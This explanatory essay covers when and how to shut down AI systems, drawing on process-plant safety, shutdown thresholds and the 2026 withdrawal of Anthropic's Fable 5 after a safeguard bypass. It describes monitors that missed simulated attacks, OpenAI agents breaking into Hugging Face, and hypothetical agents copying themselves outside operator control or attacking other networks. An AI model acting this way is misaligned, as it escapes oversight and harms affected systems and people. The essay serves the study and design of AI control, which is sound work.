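# When to shut down an AI system: escalation, fallback shutdown and the cost of false alarms

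## What a fallback shutdown is and how it can go wrong

A fallback shutdown is a drastic stop that the operator of a dangerous system holds in reserve. The operator first tries a smaller measure, called the primary response, such as blocking one action or pausing one session. The fallback shutdown is for cases in which the primary response fails or cannot be enough. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long had such stops, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are now building their own. Knowing when to use them is the hard part. Shutting down when there is no danger wastes work and may hurt people who depend on the system, but shutting down too late or not at all may do far more harm.

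### Layers of protection in a process plant

Engineers in the process industries (chemicals, oil, gas) stack several safeguards so that each can catch what the one before it missed. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from a company that makes these systems, sets out the usual layers. In a vessel where the pressure can climb too high, for example, the ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range. If the pressure drifts out of that range, an alarm sounds and an operator tries to bring it back. If the operator fails, an automatic system shuts the process down. The next layers are physical: a relief valve that lets the pressure out, then a dike that holds the spill. The last layer is the emergency services.

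An alarm signals that something may be wrong but does not itself stop the system. A trip is the activation of a shutdown, by a person or automatically. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats alarms mainly as a way to reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, by giving operators a chance to correct problems first. According to HSE, operators typically fail to take the right action one time in ten, and exceptional care over training and alarm design can reduce this to one time in a hundred at best. At the typical rate, if the pressure in a vessel ran high ten times a year, the automatic shutdown would still have to act about once a year.

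The shutdown comes after control and alarms mostly because tripping a plant is expensive. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) lists lost production as one cost of a needless trip, and describes two ways it can also reduce safety. Staff have to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. Operators who have experienced too many needless trips lose trust in the system and may bypass it, which can lead to a missed trip later.

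The shutdown is also separate from ordinary control, because a control failure can cause the danger. If both systems rely on the same broken sensor, the fault that raises the pressure also prevents the shutdown from detecting the rise. HSE therefore asks designers to look for anything the two systems share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff.

Both the ordinary layer and the separate one failed before the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. This account follows *Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck while the level kept rising. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound. An independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically,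 but it also failed. The switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, and the vapour exploded almost immediately. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

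The backup was separate, as textbooks recommend, but it did not work. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and neither managers nor contractors had dealt with the fault effectively. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that a task group of industry and regulators afterwards recommended layer of protection analysis, a method for working out, before a safeguard is installed, how reliable it has to be.

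A habit of bypassing safeguards can defeat several of them at once. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a plant where staff had switched pressure control to manual, bypassed the interlock that guarded against high pressure, and disabled the relief valves because they had leaked. A vessel burst and 29 people were injured. The site routinely bypassed safeguards to keep production going, and this habit had removed all three layers of protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or blind spot defeats several safeguards together.

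### What "the off switch" of an AI system stops

Nothing in an AI company corresponds to the valve on the petrol pipeline. "There's no actual red button that can shut off AI," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, since strong systems run across many computers at once. What an operator can do is stop things of very different sizes. (An agent, in the table, is an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

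| What the operator stops | How | What may go on running |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Refuse a command before it takes effect | The agent, which may try another route |
| A session | End one task or conversation | Other sessions of the same agent |
| An agent | Withdraw the credentials it needs | Other agents that use the same model |
| A class of workloads | Halt, for example, all training of one kind | All work outside that class |
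| A model everywhere | Refuse every request for its output | Copies outside the operator's control |
| Computing hardware | Cut the power, or withhold a licence the chips need | Work on other hardware |

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that covers the small end of this range. Axios reports that the product can halt a request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

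Larger stops are often narrower than their names suggest. The "pause" OpenAI announced in August 2026 applied only to a class of workloads. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Stopping a model everywhere is rarer, and the evidence on it is thin. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* quotes a press account saying that the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest model.

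Some proposals build the shutdown into the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off the computing power. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also wants kill switches in the hardware. He complains in TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* that safety work in software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware."

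OpenAI's Control Room, which the company announced in November 2026, is a shutdown switch that leaves parts of a system running. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), every research job gets an identifier, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that identifier still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The job's own code keeps running, however, and can still do anything that doesn't require new output from the model. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI has other tools for shutting down the models it serves to the public, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

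A demand for "an off switch" is incomplete unless it specifies what must be switched off. The question matters legally. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in July 2026, would require developers of very powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend or shut them down after certain incidents.

The distinction between an alarm and a trip in a plant applies almost unchanged to AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated monitoring alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams (the alarm), who must pause the training run or evaluation (the trip) unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause can be the primary response or the fallback shutdown, depending on how much it stops. Pausing one run is a limited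 primary response, while halting all research on a model is a fallback that an operator keeps in reserve.

Whether a shutdown is safe also depends on the condition it leaves behind. Engineers aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. HSE points out that cutting the power is enough for some processes, while others need continued action such as emergency cooling. An AI agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases may also need to keep working, because stopping it there could leave the hospital without a complete set in either one.

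### Four ways in which a stop can go wrong

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI. In this method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the people or devices that control a system and look for four ways in which their actions, or their failure to act, can lead to harm. The paper applies these four to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats.

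A fallback shutdown can also fail by not happening when it is needed. For example, the agency's staff might leave a faulty agent in service, like someone who smells burning and leaves the cooker on. Sometimes the people in control don't know that they should shut the system down. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who do know but are unwilling to, because revenue, essential services or their own reputations depend on the system.

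One mistake is to intervene when there is no need. In the agency example, staff update an agent that didn't need updating, which may cause errors elsewhere. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency brake over a harmless noise makes the same mistake. An unnecessary shutdown is a false trip, and engineers call it a spurious trip.

A fallback shutdown can come too late, after damage has begun. This counts as a missed trip, as does a shutdown that never happens. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially hard with AI, because a system may act much faster than the people in charge of it, and approvals and testing add further delays. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face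 breach* (2026).

A shutdown can fail because the system goes back into service when it should not. The agency's staff take the agent out of operation, mistakenly conclude that it is safe, and reinstate it. This is like resetting a tripped circuit breaker with the faulty kettle still plugged in. In the general method, this counts as wrong duration, which also covers a stop that lasts too long. Under HSE's guidance, a plant's trip should not reset itself unless the designers can justify it.

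### Why fewer missed trips usually mean more false ones

An operator who worries about failing to stop a dangerous session can decide to stop sessions on weaker suspicion. In a hypothetical example, a company watches 1,000 sessions, 10 of which are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all sessions that are dangerous, is 1 in 100. A monitor estimates the probability that each session is dangerous, and the company stops every session whose probability is above a chosen level, called the trip threshold.

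With the threshold at 50%, the company stops 10 sessions, of which six are dangerous and four are false trips, and it misses four dangerous ones. With the same monitor and a threshold of 5%, it stops 49 sessions, of which nine are dangerous and 40 are false trips, and it misses one. The monitor is fairly accurate on harmless sessions, since even at the lower threshold the company stops only about 4% of them. But there are 990 of them, and when danger is rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false trips than correct ones. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

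The same tradeoff occurs in hardware. Ye describes two shutdown valves in a row on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so a single stuck valve no longer prevents a shutdown. But either can also close by mistake, which makes needless closures about twice as frequent. Control Room is designed with a similar bias. If it breaks down, model output stops, so a fault in the switch halts harmless research instead of letting a dangerous job continue.

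Getting both errors down takes better evidence, finer stops or faster action.

Better evidence makes it easier to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and monitoring has plenty of room to improve. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Axios reports, the monitoring never caught half of 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. A lower threshold might have caught some of the others, but with more false alarms. A better monitor could catch them without more false alarms, but it costs more to run. OpenAI's new monitoring, which examines every token (a fragment of text that a model produces), adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

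A narrower shutdown, such as ending one session, disrupts little, so an operator can do it on weak suspicion and catch more real dangers while harmless work elsewhere continues. This helps only when the danger is confined to that session. If several agents are working together, stopping one leaves the others running.

If a stop takes effect at once, staff can spend longer ruling out a false alarm without giving the danger more time to do harm. OpenAI wants to cut Control Room's 35 seconds to zero, but its procedure also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff and up to another 30 for them to check it, so most of the time that could be saved is in detection and human judgement.

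## Estimating what a false shutdown and a missed one would cost

An operator choosing between more false shutdowns and more missed ones needs to know how much harm each would do. It is better to work this out before any alarm sounds, because afterwards there may be only minutes to decide, and the people deciding may be the ones whose revenue or reputation a shutdown would hurt.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that books appointments and updates medical records at 200 hospitals. An alarm suggests that the agent at one hospital may be changing records it shouldn't. The company can stop the agent at that hospital or at all 200, and it expects to take four hours to find out whether the alarm is real.

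### What a false trip costs

If the alarm turns out to be false, the company might face costs like these (the figures are invented):

| Cost of a four-hour false trip | Agent stopped at one hospital | Agent stopped at all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service, with staff doing the work by hand | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lost work, such as half-finished tasks to redo | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Checking and restarting | $4,000 | $100,000 |
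| Total in money | $10,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Patients whose care is delayed | 3 | 600 |

The total excludes delayed care because including it would mean putting a price on a patient's injury. Some operators will do that and others will refuse, but leaving patients out of the account altogether means counting harm to them as zero.

The length of a shutdown matters as well as its size, because the harm per hour rises as it goes on. A hospital can probably manage appointments on paper for four hours, but after four days the backlog may be hurting patients who had nothing to do with the original alarm.

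Stopping can itself be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it and the stairs halt at once, so a needless press can injure riders. Similarly, stopping the hospital agent halfway through an update could leave a patient's medication list partly old and partly new.

### Why process engineers limit false trips

As Ye explains, IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns, or false trips, for each safety function. A safety function is one automatic protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure reaches 48 bar. The limit belongs in the same document as the plant's other safety requirements.

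The limit on false trips protects safety as well as production, because false trips lead to the restart errors and bypassing described earlier. A plant that accepts any number of false trips for the sake of safety may end up less safe.

Designers still often ignore the requirement. Ye blames this partly on how the standards classify faults. A fault that shuts the plant down needlessly counts as a "safe failure", because it leaves the equipment in a safe state, whereas a fault that prevents a needed shutdown is a "dangerous failure". Safety engineers concentrate on the dangerous kind, and the standards contain no formula for the false-trip rate.

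Setting a limit for each function makes sense because different functions stop different things. An AI company could likewise set a limit for each size of stop. It might accept one false stop of a single session every day, but only one false shutdown of the whole service in ten years. The company would have to estimate these rates differently from a plant. Ye's calculations start from how often sensors and valves break, while many false trips of an AI system would come from a working monitor that misclassified harmless behaviour.

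### How false alarms change people's responses

False alarms that don't stop anything can also do harm, because people may respond more slowly to the next one. Hospitals have plenty of experience with this problem, known as alarm fatigue. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours in an intensive care unit and on an ordinary ward. The children's monitors sounded 5,070 alarms in that time.

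The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly identified the child's condition and called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms were not actionable, and on the ward 99% were not. The researchers also timed nurses' responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same child's monitor had given in the previous two hours (fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or 80 and more). Nurses took longer to come when there had been more of these alarms.

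Alarm fatigue could explain this, but the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Nurses may have been busier when monitors were noisiest. A nurse who knows that one child's sensor keeps slipping off may also be right to finish another task first.

An AI company could face false-alarm rates close to that hospital's. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, the company that set its threshold at 5% stopped 49 sessions, and 40 of them (82%) were harmless. If a run of false alarms makes staff five minutes slower to respond the next time, the harm from those false alarms includes whatever damage a real danger would do in those five minutes.

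### What a missed trip costs

For a missed shutdown, the hospital company has to estimate how much harm the agent would do before someone stopped it by other means. If the agent wrongly changes 50 records an hour at one hospital and nobody notices for a day, staff have 1,200 records to correct. If all 200 hospitals are running the same faulty version, the total is 240,000.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. Staff can restore a changed record from a backup, but they can't take back the wrong dose a nurse gave because of it. Delay can make reversible harm permanent. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt was tightening around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. He died ten days later.

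An estimate of the harm from a missed shutdown should include only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. It should leave out records the agent changed before the alarm, since shutting it down wouldn't undo those changes. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, shutting this one down prevents much less than the full damage of the attack. The US government and Anthropic disagreed over a question like this in June 2026.

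### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon warned the US government that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Friday night Fable 5 was offline for everyone, and Anthropic was withdrawing Mythos 5 too.

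Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials first asked the company to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and that it refused. Officials told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade it. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. These accounts can all be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of a dispute that had begun the day before.

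The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call. If the danger was as urgent as the deadline implied, those hours belong in the estimate of harm from a missed shutdown.

The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the models. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The ban therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a shutdown for everyone, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality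 in real time.

### Whether the danger justified the withdrawal

The government was concerned about what the underlying model could do. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. On this view, only the safeguards kept the public from using unusually dangerous abilities, so a way to bypass them was serious even if the first example looked minor.

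Officials had also worried about Mythos before Amazon's warning. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said the model had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that such suspicions were part of the reason for the controls (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

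The government also complained about how Anthropic had reacted. According to Semafor, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as not a serious risk and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision before Congress, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that there had been no review across government departments and said none was required.

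Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. It tested several less capable models, some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

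The company also objected to the standard the order implied. It said in its June statement that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that developers would have to halt essentially all new releases if one narrow bypass justified a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem, and that the concern about China involved a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had already withdrawn without any threat of export controls.

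Outsiders can't settle this from public information. Anthropic's tests are specific, and if they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that particular help from attackers. But the company had a great deal to lose from a shutdown, and tests of one bypass can't show that nobody would have found a broader one. The government's case is harder to examine because, as Perez points out, the government disclosed no specific national security finding. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the shutdown was needed, since no attack would follow either a needless shutdown or a successful one.

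Some observers thought the danger was small. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed that the safeguards had not really failed, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He also wrote that the White House needs the power to demand such a shutdown when it has a good reason. His position makes sense if a short voluntary pause would have been much less disruptive than the shutdown that followed.

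### What the withdrawal cost and how it ended

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories, who included people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the withdrawal hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies abroad also lost some of their ability to defend their own systems. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, feared that American companies would now avoid building models for defensive security research in the long term.

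Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some customers could switch to them. The software company Notion moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to a notice in IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). A customer who can switch loses the advantages of the original model rather than the whole service, so a tested replacement reduces the harm from a false shutdown.

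The shutdown was more disruptive because it was so broad. Amazon had reported one way to bypass one model's safeguards. The government responded by barring all foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic cut off every user because it could not tell which ones were foreign nationals. The company described this as recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American users could have kept their access. A filter aimed only at the reported bypass would have disrupted far fewer people, but nobody had built one by 12 June. The harm a shutdown causes therefore depends partly on which narrower measures the operator has prepared.

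The models came back in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

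During the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new arrangement therefore still produces false alarms, probably more than before, but a user who triggers one just gets a weaker answer to one question.

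Anthropic has also proposed a method for judging such bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. The first score reflects the point that only preventable harm counts. None of the four measures whether victims could recover from the attack, so an operator would have to estimate that separately. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such scores beforehand, they would at least have known which facts to argue about on 12 June.

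### Whether a possible catastrophe outweighs every false trip

Some people believe that advanced AI could do so much damage that the cost of any false trip would be trivial by comparison. Suppose the hospital company thinks that a runaway version of its agent could cause $10 trillion of harm. Stopping the agent everywhere costs $1.3 million, so a one-in-seven-million chance of preventing that harm would be enough to justify the stop.

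In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend extreme caution about risks of total, irreversible loss. They argue that the ordinary weighing of harms against benefits fails for these risks, because after such a loss nobody survives to benefit from the occasions when the gamble succeeded. Repeated exposure increases the danger. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century.

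Critics reply that nobody can measure a chance of one in seven million. If the hospital company puts the chance at one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million and it should shut the agent down. If it puts the chance at one in 100 million, the expected loss is $100,000 and it should keep the agent running. Nobody could tell from past cases which figure is right. The chance will probably be just as small after four hours, so the same calculation would keep the agent off for another four hours, and eventually permanently.

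The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward in return. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make up for Pascal's doubt.

Those who favour caution can reply that a probability nobody has measured may be large or tiny, and a company with a new kind of system often can't tell which. They can also limit their argument, as Taleb and colleagues do, to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. That excludes a few hundred wrong entries in one hospital's records. And a stop can be temporary if the company can use the time to learn something that would change its estimate.

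The critics can still object that shutting down may itself lead to disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution, because all of them carry risks. For example, if the security leaders were right that withdrawing Fable 5 weakened defenders, the withdrawal also slightly raised the chance that a catastrophic cyberattack would succeed. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, the size of the possible harm is no longer enough to decide between them, and someone has to estimate which catastrophe is more likely.

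Part of this dispute is about whether to run the system at all. The operator should decide that before putting the system into service, based on the danger present every day, with or without an alarm. When an alarm sounds, the operator should ask how much it raises the probability of disaster. Learning that the agent at one hospital is changing the wrong records barely affects the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the company can leave the catastrophe out of that decision.

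Suppose instead that the company learned agents were copying themselves to computers outside its control, and this raised the estimate from one in 100 million to one in 100,000. The expected loss would then be $100 million, against $1.3 million for stopping the agent everywhere. Stopping would still be the better choice even if the new estimate were ten times too high. The more cautious side will still worry about the everyday estimate, because a company that has set it far too low may never get an alarm that prompts it to correct the estimate.

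## Setting the threshold for shutdown

With estimates of what a false trip and a missed one would cost, an operator can calculate where to set the trip threshold.

Suppose a company sells AI agents that work inside its customers' computer networks. It fears that an agent might start attacking other networks and do $1 billion of damage. Shutting down the whole service while staff investigate would cost $5 million. These figures are invented, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that xAI's safety framework counts a malicious use of its models as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

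### Shutting down compared with doing nothing

Call the probability of real danger p and the loss L. If the company does nothing, its expected loss, meaning the average over many cases like this one, is pL. Shutting down costs a sum C whether or not the danger is real, and it may not work. If e is the chance that a shutdown prevents the loss, the company pays C and still has a p(1 − e) chance of losing L. Shutting down is therefore better when

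C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, so the company should shut down when

p > C/(eL).

If a shutdown works 99% of the time, the threshold is $5 million divided by $990 million, or about 0.5%. At that probability the company would shut down about 200 times for each real danger and break even, because 200 shutdowns cost about as much as the one loss they prevent. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, if stops always work, the same formula gives a threshold of 5% when a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a stop, and 50% when it costs twice as much.

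Some operators would count C only when the trip turns out to be false. If the danger is real, they reason, the company will have to stop the service sooner or later anyway, so stopping it now costs nothing extra. Assuming that shutdown always works, the expected cost of shutting down is then (1 − p)C, against pL for doing nothing, and the company should shut down when

p > C/(C + L).

In the example, this formula also gives about 0.5%. The two formulas nearly agree when a shutdown costs little compared with the loss and almost always works, but they differ when the two costs are similar. If a shutdown costs half as much as the loss and always works, the threshold is 50% when the company counts C on every trip and 33% when it counts C only on false ones.

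Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the standard medical rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. With C in place of H, the threshold becomes C/(C + L) if B is L, and C/(eL) if B is eL − C.

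Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, a mistake that is also easy to make with AI. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is trying to attack other networks, and that one attempt in ten would succeed and do $1 billion of damage. It can set p at 1% and L at $100 million, or p at 0.1% and L at $1 billion. If it sets p at 0.1% and L at $100 million, it has allowed for failed attempts twice and understated the expected loss by a factor of ten.

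They also let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. An AI company may do something similar without admitting it, because it pays for a shutdown while outsiders bear most of the damage from an attack. If it gives its own losses ten times as much weight as outsiders' losses, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%.

### Adding a limited response

The company has the cheaper option of suspending only the agents of the customer where the alarm sounded, which costs c = $50,000 and works with probability r = 90%. The expected cost of the suspension is c + p(1 − r)L, so it is better than doing nothing when p is above c/(rL), which is about 0.0056%, or one in 18,000.

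Going straight to a full shutdown is better than suspending the one customer when

C + p(1 − e)L < c + p(1 − r)L,

which rearranges to

p > (C − c)/((e − r)L).

The shutdown costs $4.95 million more than the limited response and protects against another nine percentage points of a $1 billion loss, or $90 million. Dividing the extra cost by the extra protection gives a threshold of 5.5%, eleven times what it was when the company had no limited response.

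| Probability of real danger | Best single response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0056% | Carry on |
| 0.0056% to 5.5% | Suspend one customer's agents |
| Above 5.5% | Shut down the whole service |

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides medical decisions in a similar way. Doctors should leave the patient alone below one threshold, treat at once above a higher one, and order a test in between. A suspension does more than a test because it may prevent the harm as well as give staff time to investigate.

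Because the company loses so little from the suspension, it should use it unless it is almost certain that the alarm is false. In the example, it would have to be more than 99.99% sure. OpenAI asks for similar confidence in its 30-minute rule, under which staff must "conclusively determine" that an alert is false to avoid a pause.

The shutdown threshold depends heavily on how much more often a shutdown works than the suspension. If the shutdown worked 92% of the time instead of 99%, the threshold would rise from 5.5% to about 25%. If it worked no more often than the suspension, it would never be worth the extra money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives reasons why a shutdown's chance of working may be well below 100%. The dangerous activity may involve several systems in different organisations, and people or other programs may already have acted on what the first system produced.

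### When the shutdown can wait

So far the company has had to choose one response, with no chance to change it later. In practice it can suspend the one customer first, then shut everything down if the suspension fails and staff notice in time. Suppose they notice 80% of such failures in time.

If the danger is real, the suspension fails in one case out of ten. When staff notice, the company pays $5 million for the shutdown and still has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, so the case costs it $15 million on average. When they don't notice, it loses the full $1 billion. A failed suspension therefore costs 0.8 × $15 million plus 0.2 × $1 billion, which is $212 million on average. As only one suspension in ten fails, the expected cost of waiting is

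$50,000 + p × $21.2 million.

The expected cost of an immediate shutdown is

$5 million + p × $10 million.

The two are equal when p is about 44%, so the ability to follow up raises the threshold for immediate shutdown from 5.5% to about 44%. The new threshold depends heavily on how often staff notice a failure.

| Chance that staff notice a failed suspension in time | Threshold for immediate shutdown |
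|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 87% or more | None: suspending first is better even if danger is certain |

A fallback shutdown can wait only if someone will see the primary response fail in time to act. The staff at Buncefield had no such warning, because the alarms depended on the gauge that had stuck. An AI company whose monitoring runs on the same machines as its agents could also get no warning, so it should use the 5.5% threshold, however good its shutdown switch is.

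The 44% figure leaves out follow-up shutdowns that prove needless. If staff wrongly concluded in one harmless case out of ten that the suspension had failed, the threshold would fall slightly, to about 42%. The assumption that the shutdown still works 99% of the time after the suspension has failed is more serious, because whatever defeated the suspension might also hamper the shutdown. If the delayed shutdown worked only half the time, the threshold for shutting down immediately would drop to about 10%.

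### What an alarm means when danger is rare

To use any of these thresholds, the company has to know how likely danger is once an alarm has sounded. Suppose its agents run 10 million sessions a year, one of which is dangerous, and its detector catches 95% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In an average year, the detector produces 0.95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is real is about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500.

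That is just enough to justify suspending one customer's agents (the threshold was 0.0056%), but far too low to justify shutting down the service. Responding to every alarm with a suspension would cost about $500 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $855 million. Responding to every alarm with a full shutdown would cost $50 billion a year and, at 27 shutdowns a day, leave customers with hardly any service.

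People who overlook how rare the danger is commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that records a million events a day, with two attempted break-ins that each leave traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected security staff to stop caring when the alarm went off.

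Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a detector is useless if nobody acts on its signals, but acting on every signal is costly. The paper proposes rules for waiting before responding. How much waiting helps depends on what staff can learn in the meantime.

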